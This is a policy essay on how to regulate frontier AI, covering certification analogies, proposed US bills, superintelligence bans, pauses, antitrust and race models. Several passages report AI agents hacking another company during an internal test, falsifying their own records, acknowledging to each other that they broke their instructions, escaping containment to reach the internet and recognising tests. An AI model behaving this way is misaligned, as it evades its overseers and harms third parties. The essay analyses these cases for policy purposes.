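An aircraft manufacturer applies to the FAA for a type certificate, which approves a design. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on which safety rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that it meets them. The manufacturer then analyses and tests the design, on the ground and in flight. Many of the requirements are precise. For example, an airliner's structure must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service for at least three seconds, and a system failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Each finished aircraft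 also needs its own certificate, major design changes need new approval, and the FAA can order repairs or ground a whole fleet.

New drugs go through trials that expose more people at each stage. Phase 1 usually involves fewer than 100 people and mainly tests safety and dosage. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 often involves thousands. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then reviews the evidence, normally aiming to finish in about ten months. The company can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it, even if the review takes longer.

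The United States once had a drug rule much like OpenAI's deadline. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who received an application for thalidomide in 1960, repeatedly found it incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. By the time the company gave up, doctors elsewhere had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. In 1962 Congress replaced the 60-day rule with a requirement that the FDA approve a new drug before it could be sold. Kelsey could hold thalidomide back only because she could restart the 60-day period, and OpenAI's blueprint gives CAISI no such power.

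Three conditions that make these systems work are missing or weak for AI.

Engineers mostly know how aircraft fail, and regulators have studied accidents and written rules for metal fatigue, bird strikes and frozen sensors. Nobody has a comparable list of failures for AI models. The best understood risk is cyberattacks, where testers can watch a model break into a system, and the least understood is loss of control, where researchers are still discovering what agents do.

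AI also lacks agreed tests with clear passing marks. It has no equivalent of the rule that an aircraft wing must withstand one and a half times the maximum expected load. Anthropic's biology tests gave ambiguous results, and some models can recognise when they are being tested.

A certified aircraft design stays the same until the manufacturer applies to change it, but a model can become more dangerous when its developer trains it further, connects it to new tools or lets it run for longer on each problem. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation, and Anthropic would require a new system card when capabilities rise or safeguards weaken materially. Neither company has said how large a change would have to be.

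These differences are serious, but they don't show that certification has to wait. Congress first required federal approval of aircraft designs in 1926, decades before engineers properly understood metal fatigue in pressurised cabins. Investigators learned from crashes, and regulators improved the tests. That was acceptable because one crash killed a few people and didn't endanger the industry's other customers, but accidents would be a poor way to learn about a superintelligence.

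Aviation also shows how approval can fail. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. Flight-control software that relied on a single sensor contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. A House committee later criticised the FAA for its oversight and for delegating so much to Boeing. An AI law could repeat this mistake if it relied on evaluators who were too close to developers.

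AI regulation could borrow more from the stages of a drug trial than from the final approval. A developer could first give a model to a few vetted users, much as Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies. It could then give the model to a larger group, and release it publicly only if nothing serious went wrong. The stages would have to be short, because a model that waited even one year would probably be obsolete. Amodei says that a typical drug takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he wants to speed this up because AI may produce many more drugs.

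Amodei thinks the comparison with aircraft suits the current stage of AI, but that the most powerful systems may soon be more like weaponisable nuclear material. If so, they would need stricter rules than the ones he proposes. Regulators certify aircraft because they expect nearly all approved designs to be safe enough for ordinary passengers. They could not expect this of a superintelligence whose behaviour nobody could predict, however many tests it had passed.

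### Models that stay inside the company

Rules that apply at release don't cover the earlier period when a developer uses a new model internally. The model may write the company's code, run experiments and help train its successor. During this time, a dangerous model could escape, be stolen or contribute to recursive self-improvement.

This gap matters more as progress speeds up. At their November pace, METR's time horizons would more than triple in six months. A company that kept each new model to itself for that long would be working with systems far ahead of the ones regulators had tested. Strict release rules might encourage this, because a model that would have trouble passing the test could still be very useful for research inside the company.

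OpenAI proposes to address the problem through its periodic outside assessments, which would cover internal models. Organisations certified by CAISI would assess developers above certain capability thresholds. The results would go to CAISI, which would advise policymakers on whether to do more. OpenAI proposes no power to stop a developer from using a model internally, and the compulsory CAISI evaluation applies only before public release.

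Anthropic's framework would require developers to include in each risk report any internal model that is substantially riskier than their public ones. The evaluator would have access to the most capable models, so it could examine these too. But reports would be due only every six months, so a company could start using a model just after one report and not have to describe it until the next. It is also unclear whether the proposed remedies would apply to internal models. The framework refers to models that a developer "deploys internally", which suggests that they count as deployed, but most of the discussion of blocking seems to be about releases. Unless the law made this clear, a court would have to guess what Congress meant.

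The attack on Hugging Face in July, a month after both proposals, is a useful test of their reporting rules. OpenAI's blueprint would have companies report critical incidents "involving deployed models". It may well not have required a report of this attack, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal test and one of the models was unreleased. Anthropic's definition is more likely to cover the attack, but only because it includes models that deceive their developer to evade its controls. METR found that agents had falsified parts of their records, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. The developer could still argue that the deception didn't materially increase the risk of catastrophe. Companies should have to report an agent's unauthorised attack on another company whether or not deception increased that risk.

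A law could close most of the gap by applying its requirements at a model's first serious use instead of at its release. For example, a developer might have to complete the dangerous-capability tests before letting a new frontier model connect to the internet or run unsupervised on the developer's research computers. These tests would slow research somewhat, and developers produce too many intermediate versions to evaluate individually. The law would therefore need a threshold based on capability or access, so that routine experiments were exempt.

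### Legal limits and commercial interests

Under American law, a power to block releases would be easier to defend if Congress granted it explicitly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could decide questions of great economic and political significance. An agency probably couldn't derive a power to block frontier models from a vague duty to promote safety. Bullock makes a similar point about audits, and wants Congress to write the consequence of a bad audit into the statute.

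A developer might also argue that software is speech and that compulsory approval is censorship. In 1999 a federal appeals panel accepted a similar argument about encryption source code. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government relaxed its rules. It is unsettled whether the argument would work for a model's parameters. If it did, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, suggests that the regulator would have to go to court quickly and prove its case, and that any ban before the ruling would have to be brief. Anthropic's court route comes close to this.

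Going to court would also help with fines. The Supreme Court decided in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that people whom the Securities and Exchange Commission accuses of fraud have a right to a jury when it seeks civil penalties. An AI agency that imposed its own fines for false safety statements might face the same objection. Going to court is slower, so Congress would need to combine it with temporary orders for emergencies.

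Private evaluators also raise a legal problem, because American courts have long been suspicious of laws that give private parties power over competitors or others. Anthropic's scheme would probably survive a court challenge, since a government agency would still decide whether to act on an evaluator's findings. Khan adds that an agency can't rewrite binding rules whenever the technology changes. It normally has to publish its proposal, take comments and give reasons. These steps protect against regulatory capture, but they make the "adaptive" institution that OpenAI wants slower than the word suggests.

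Both companies would gain from parts of their own plans. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. The high revenue and spending thresholds weaken the first accusation, since they exempt most start-ups. But a start-up that grew past them would face a new expense that a larger rival could more easily afford.

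OpenAI has the opposite interest. Its plan would remove state frontier laws, leave every release decision with the developer and rule out a delay if CAISI ran late. Khan also notes that the plan defines safety narrowly, as protection from catastrophe. It leaves out privacy, discrimination and fraud, which cost a company with many consumer products much more to deal with day to day. She calls this choice defensible as well as convenient. The timing of preemption is harder to defend. Congress can preempt state laws with one sentence, but CAISI's tests and the certified assessors may take years to put in place, so Congress could abolish working state laws before their replacement existed.

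### Three bills in Congress

The draft bill that Bullock criticised is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. Its 45 sections cover subjects from schools to labour statistics, and its frontier provisions would require safety frameworks, incident reports and regular assessments by private auditors, whose licences CAISI could revoke. That would do more than Illinois can to prevent a race to the bottom, although the draft does not make clear what would follow a bad audit.

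On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier part of this plan as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times Anthropic's figure, but counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

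The bill goes further than either company on internal use. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from their models, "including internal use", and could pay penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The largest would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards reduced the risk enough. The commerce secretary could also issue emergency orders suspending or restricting the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. An order against development could apply to a model the company never planned to sell. The bill would also override some state laws.

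King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising legislative proposal so far because it licenses verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. This approach should help the rules keep up with new models, but it also gives the verifiers a great deal of influence, so the conflict-of-interest rules matter as much as the emergency power.

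Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026). The secretary of homeland security could order them to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The grounds for an order include loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage (TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*). A company that defied an emergency shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day (Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*).

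This bill is a useful backstop but a poor substitute for testing. Two of its three grounds for an order apply only after people have died or suffered heavy losses. The third, loss of control, could apply earlier. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the bill defines it as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. The Hugging Face attack seems to fit that definition, but Tom's Hardware describes the orders as applying when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm, so they might not cover a model still in testing.

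| Bill | Power to stop a model | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | No clear power, even after a bad audit | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in July and sent to House committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary, after loss of control or serious harm | Introduced in July |

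None of the three has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In August, Lieu was still urging Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the end of the year (Office of Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

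In June the House Science Committee also advanced a narrower measure, Obernolte's bill to give CAISI a permanent basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). OpenAI's scheme can't work without such an agency, and Anthropic's would need something similar. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

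## Pausing or banning the development of superintelligence

All three of these bills would let a company build superintelligence as long as nothing went badly wrong on the way. People who want a pause or a ban think this default is wrong. Their argument has three premises:

1. Nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent system under control.
2. If control failed, nobody could reverse the failure.
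3. The failure might come without any reliable warning.

They conclude that developers should stop until somebody has shown that superintelligence can be built safely.

Few people dispute that the first premise is true today. Weil, who would rather rely on lawsuits, largely agrees with it. People disagree more about whether researchers will solve the problem in time. The second premise follows if the system can outwit anyone who tries to switch it off.

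The third premise is harder to defend, because warnings have already come. Sanders cited the attack on Hugging Face when he announced his bill to ban superintelligence, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions. But we can rely on warnings only if failures become visible before they become fatal. Failures may stay hidden, since some models can recognise a test and OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records. The attack is good evidence that AI is difficult to control, but much weaker evidence that people will notice the next failure in time.

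Even if all three premises are true, they don't show that a ban is the right policy. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It finds that the case for stopping also depends on two further claims, that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that governments must enact it now. The book argues for both "far less fully" than for the danger itself. The book also assumes that current methods can reach superintelligence. If they can't, a ban would prevent nothing, though a pause on large models would still be expensive.

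### Who has to prove what

Most current law lets AI developers continue when the evidence about safety is unclear. When Anthropic's biology trial gave unclear results, for example, the company could lawfully keep building more capable models. Under a ban that lasted until safety was shown, it would have had to stop.

Prohibition is also stricter than licensing. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers would proceed "safely and controllably", along with "strong public buy-in" (*Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). No company could meet these conditions alone, whereas a company applying for a licence has to produce evidence about its own model.

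When the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the statement, more than 50,000 people had signed it, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. A one-sentence statement can attract such a broad coalition partly because it leaves the hard questions open. This one doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or how large a majority would count as a consensus.

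The first condition may be impossible to meet. Researchers would have to agree that superintelligence was safe without having a superintelligent system to study, and Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once such a system exists. A supporter of the ban could answer that people should not build something whose safety they can only discover by building it. That answer is consistent with the three premises, but it means a conditional ban could become permanent.

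### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Legislators in Britain have a bill with the same aim, according to Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The American bill combines three regulatory postures:

- It permanently forbids anyone to build or deploy superintelligence.
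- It immediately pauses work on "advanced" AI, which its official summary defines as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations.
- After the pause, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence.

These terms come from *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that each advanced system would also need federal approval before deployment, and that violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) compares these prison terms to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and says companies would face a "corporate death penalty." Prison partly solves the problem that Shavell identified, because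 it can deter an executive even when the possible harm far exceeds the company's assets.

The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. That could take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau issued its main mortgage rules two and a half years later. The staffing condition would also let a president prolong the pause by leaving posts empty.

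Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, opposes the bill even though he supports regulation. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but rejects a permanent ban by one country. Marcus has a point, although a later Congress could repeal the ban. If somebody found a way to control superintelligence, the first premise would be false and the argument would no longer support a ban. The 2025 Statement allows for that possibility, while the bill leaves it to a future Congress.

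Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong".

### Whether the bill would ban today's AI

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. Their early September summary covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By Stan's account, the introduced text covers a system that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks. A second definition covers any system that could work out how to destroy humanity or strip it of power, and do it.

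The new wording is narrower, but it is still much broader than Bostrom's because it doesn't require AI to outperform humans by a large margin. Its scope also depends on which humans AI is compared with. A leading model today could probably do most written tasks better than an average adult, but experts would still do many of them better than the model. A court that read "human" as "average human" might decide that superintelligence already exists.

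The bill's list of warning signs causes more trouble. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the bill also bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

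Current models have at least part of both traits. OpenAI's agents already complete many research tasks without help, and some of them broke into Hugging Face. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reported that two leading developers disclosed in the same week of September that AI was increasingly building its own next version. According to Reason, the sponsors' press release also said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI".

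The charge is largely correct, and the sponsors said when they announced the bill that this was its purpose. Casar said that AI companies had already built models too powerful to control properly and that Congress should ban such systems immediately. The sponsors' early summary also offers a milder remedy than destroying every such model, which is to have the new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to resist a shutdown.

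That answer works better for hacking than for research. A developer can train a model to refuse to attack computers, though such safeguards are imperfect. But it can't easily remove the ability to help with AI research from a model that is good at programming and mathematics, because the research uses those same skills. If the leading models all have a forbidden trait, the pause and the charters would also have little left to regulate. The ban on possession might even apply to people who have downloaded a capable open-weight model, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

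The drafters could fix much of this by attaching a measured level to each trait, like the triggers in an if-then commitment. They could also make the traits grounds for a compulsory test instead of criminal liability.

### A narrower ban on self-improvement

In November Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X, the day after METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. According to Reason, he then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on this subject alone would be a priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican support.

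A narrow ban would deal mainly with the third premise, because self-improvement could shorten the time between a visible problem and a disaster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether AI progress would accelerate once AI systems could do all AI research, even without any more chips. Better software means better automated researchers, but each further improvement is harder to find. In a simple version of such a model, let r be the number of times software doubles in quality for each doubling of all the research ever done. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, then:

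time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^((1 − r) / r)

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. When r is 1, every doubling takes six months, so five take two and a half years. When r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so five take more than 15 years. When r is 1.5, five take about 20 months, and the last takes only ten weeks. A government could respond in time in the slowest case but probably not in the fastest. Nobody knows what r is for AI research at this level of automation.

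It is hard to define what the law would forbid. Reason found that the Sanders-Casar bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. AI already writes code at the companies that build it, so a ban on any AI help with AI research would outlaw ordinary work. A ban that applied only when no person was involved would be easy to avoid, because an employee could approve a thousand changes a day without reading them.

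A limit on how much computing power a company's own AI agents may use for AI research would be easier to enforce. Inspectors could check compliance against the company's records, and Congress could raise or lower the limit. It wouldn't prevent superintelligence, since human researchers could still develop it more slowly, and it wouldn't stop agents from using a method that needed very little computing power.

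### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI proposes the strictest terms. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². Anyone with a computing cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer.

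The treaty's limit on chips would make its limit on training easier to enforce. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations. That would give a government plenty of time to find a violator. But the training limit is very low. Even DeepSeek's V3 took more than three times as many operations, so the treaty would forbid anyone to train a similar model from scratch, which the Sanders-Casar pause would allow.

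MIRI's drafters say their numbers are guesses that need more study. They suggest that a final treaty might leave such details to separate agreements, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did with inspections. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* quotes a related treaty text that would forbid anything that "materially advance[s]" towards superintelligence, because nobody knows how much more progress would produce it. This is a sensible reason for a margin of safety, but "materially advance" could cover much of computer science without a precise definition.

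| Proposal | What it forbids | How it would be enforced | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Statement | Developing superintelligence | Not specified | When scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
| Sanders-Casar ban | Superintelligence, and systems with a precursor trait | Prison and the closure of companies | Only if Congress repeals it |
| Sanders-Casar pause | Work on systems at or above 10²⁵ operations | The same penalties | When the new department is staffed and has set rules |
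| Casar's narrower bill | Recursive self-improvement | Not yet drafted | When people have better control, in Casar's view |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and some research | Monitoring of chips and how people use them | When development can proceed safely |

Whether other countries would keep to such a treaty, and how anyone could check, is a separate problem.

### Lost benefits

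A ban might prevent or delay cures and other discoveries that only superintelligence could make. The Future of Life Institute replies that AI tools could still help people flourish and solve their most pressing problems. A system that only designs proteins, for example, is not a superintelligence.

This reply works well for the 2025 Statement, which forbids only superintelligence, but less well for the Sanders-Casar bill and MIRI's treaty, which would also stop work on general-purpose models that scientists already use. Specialised tools also might not be enough to cure ageing, the benefit on which Bostrom's results largely depend. In economic models, the justifiable wait can range from none to decades, depending mostly on how fast safety improves in the meantime. A pause would therefore be much easier to defend if the law imposing it also funded safety research and measured the results.

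### Work in secret

Another objection is that a ban would drive research underground, where less careful people would do it with no oversight. The strength of this objection depends on the size of the forbidden project.

Training a model with 10²⁵ operations in a year would take roughly 800 H100 chips. With cooling, they would draw about one megawatt, which an ordinary industrial building could supply, so a developer could probably hide the training run. Using 10²⁷ operations in a year would take about 80,000 chips and 110 megawatts, as much electricity as some 90,000 American homes use. Utilities, chip suppliers and hundreds of employees would know about the run, and any of them might tell the government.

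A ban would therefore be easiest to enforce against the large companies that are closest to superintelligence now. Monitoring would have to continue for as long as the ban did, and enforcement would get harder every year because better methods would let a hidden project do more with the same chips. MIRI's restrictions on research are meant partly to prevent this, but stopping people from sharing ideas is much more intrusive than counting chips.

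### Computing power that builds up during a pause

A pause could also make progress more sudden once it ended. If new chips doubled the available computing power every year, and better methods doubled what developers could achieve with it, effective computing power would grow fourfold each year, or 16-fold over two years. If developers stopped only their large training runs for those two years, the first model afterwards could use the full 16-fold increase at once.

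| What stops for two years | Increase available at the end |
|---|---|
| Large training runs | 16 times |
| Large training runs and new chips | 4 times |
| Large training runs, new chips and research on methods | None |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate where the objection is right. The model at the end of the pause would be no more powerful than the one developers would have built by then without a pause. Society would lose the intermediate models, on which researchers could have found problems while the stakes were lower, but it would gain two years to work on safety and write rules.

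A pause might also reduce investment in chips, since companies would have less reason to buy them. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would limit the growth of computing capacity directly by halting construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. The moratorium would also affect ordinary cloud computing, which is a serious drawback.

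An easier way is to end the pause gradually. A regulator could let each new training run use at most twice as much effective computing power as the last, with four months of tests after each one. A 16-fold increase would then take four steps, or 16 months. The Sanders-Casar pause could end this way if the new department wrote such a limit into its rules, but the sudden jump would still happen if the government simply let the pause expire.

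### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has stopped some of its own frontier work twice. On 18 August 2026, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*). METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) found that OpenAI had not been monitoring reinforcement learning runs when METR and Redwood Research began to test its monitoring system. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026).

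The second pause was broader. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company describes what it has changed:

- Frontier training now runs without live internet access.
- OpenAI's strongest models continually try to find holes in the containment.
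- A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- Staff must make an evidence-based argument that a model is safe, and a review takes place before it moves from research to use by staff and then to release.

These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible, since OpenAI stopped without any promise from its rivals to do the same. But its pause lasted only 11 days. At METR's November rate, time horizons grow by about 7% in that time, so OpenAI risked falling only slightly behind. It also had a specific fault to repair and could resume once that was done. A pause on superintelligence could not end that way, because nobody knows which repairs would make superintelligence safe.

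Biologists once paused research in a way closer to what the campaigners want. In 1974 leading scientists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. Researchers largely complied, met at Asilomar in California the next year to agree on precautions, and resumed most of the work under rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. They had much less money at stake than AI companies do, and they could make experiments safer with known methods, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria.

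### The antitrust obstacle to an agreed slowdown

AI companies would find a long pause easier if they all stopped together. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too.

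American antitrust law makes it legally risky for AI companies to agree among themselves to pause development. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to agree on restraints of trade, and an agreement to release better products later looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. Safety concerns may not excuse the agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that they couldn't justify the agreement by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

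On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

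Similar speeches will not be enough for the subscribers' case, because in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to present facts, beyond parallel behaviour, that plausibly suggest an actual agreement. A company that pauses on its own, as OpenAI did, has not made an agreement. But even a weak lawsuit can discourage companies from talking, because it is expensive to defend and losing defendants pay three times the damage.

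The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered a business group's question in November opposed a formal antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, since companies discussing safety could use a broad exemption to fix prices or keep out new rivals. Guidance would help companies share test results and report dangerous incidents to one another. It would do less for an agreed slowdown in AI development, because private customers could still sue even if the Justice Department promised not to.

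Congress could avoid the problem by ordering the slowdown itself. Companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), competitors have also generally been free to lobby together for a law, even one that restricts competition. AI companies may therefore lawfully join in publicly asking Congress to impose a pause that they could not safely agree to among themselves.

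## Whether rivalry between countries defeats strict national rules

An act of Congress could slow every American AI company, but it would not bind Chinese ones. Opponents of strict rules therefore say that if America slowed down alone, it would lose its power without reducing the risk of disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the American Enterprise Institute made this case against the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. The institute warned that a halt by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and noted that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

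The argument has three premises:

1. Rivals are close enough to overtake a country that slows down.
2. They would not slow down as well.
3. Coming second is worse than the extra risk of disaster that racing brings.

### The race as a two-country game

Suppose that countries A and B each choose whether to race or hold back. If they make the same choice, each gets 60. If only one races, it gets 100 and the other gets 10. If either races, there is also a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves both with 0 instead. These numbers are invented. The table gives the average results, with A's first.

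| 10% danger | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 60, 60 | 9, 90 |
| A races | 90, 9 | 54, 54 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (90 rather than 60) or races (54 rather than 9). The same is true for B, so both race and get 54 each, although they would have got 60 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) finds the same structure behind most calls to race. The next case raises the danger to 50% and keeps everything else the same.

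| 50% danger | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 60, 60 | 5, 50 |
| A races | 50, 5 | 30, 30 |

Racing against a country that holds back now brings only 50, so neither country gains by breaking a mutual pause. But if one country races, the other still does better by racing too, which brings it 30 instead of 5. This makes the dilemma a coordination game, in which each country should do what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, A should hold back if it is at least 71% sure that B will.

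The change happens when the danger passes 40%. If a disaster were far worse than losing the race, with a value of, say, −500 instead of 0, the change would happen at just under 7%.

Roussel and colleagues get a similar result from a fuller model, in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A mutual pause becomes stable once both countries think that losing control of AI would do enough harm compared with the winner's advantage. A pause is hardest to sustain when the countries are nearly level, because cutting corners is then most likely to decide who wins. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, but they concede that the room for a moratorium looks limited at present.

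*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes the opposite, that players will race however large the catastrophe, because it would hit all of them. The second table also shows this effect. If B is already racing, A faces the same 50% danger whether or not it races, so the danger doesn't affect A's decision.

Much therefore depends on whether a second racer adds to the danger. It probably does, since each project could lose control of a system. If each racer adds a separate risk of disaster, and a disaster counts as −500, A should hold back even when B races once each risk exceeds about 9%. Someone who puts the risk that high has a selfish reason to support strict rules at home, whatever China does.

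### Racing to the Precipice

Both of those papers treat the danger of racing as given. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let the competitors choose it. Their model has four variables:

- n, the number of teams trying to build the first powerful AI;
- c, a team's capability, which is a random number between 0 and μ;
- s, the team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety);
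- e, the enmity between teams, from 0 (they don't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions cost speed. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team cuts its precautions until going any faster is no longer worth the added risk. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, the result is:

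chance of disaster = 1 − μ / (e × n)

or zero if μ is at least e × n. The table applies the model's formulas with μ set at 1.5, which means that skill can matter one and a half times as much as skimping on safety.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
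| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

More competitors usually make a disaster more likely, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. A team's recklessness matters only if that team wins, and with five teams any one of them will usually lose, so each has less reason to be careful. Reducing enmity between teams lowers the risk in every case.

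In the model, information makes the race more dangerous because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, has more reason to take risks. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team sets its safety in proportion to its lead, so halving the lead halves its precautions. Public rankings of AI systems could have this effect. But the model doesn't include a regulator who could use the same information to stop a dangerous project, so it is a poor argument against transparency rules.

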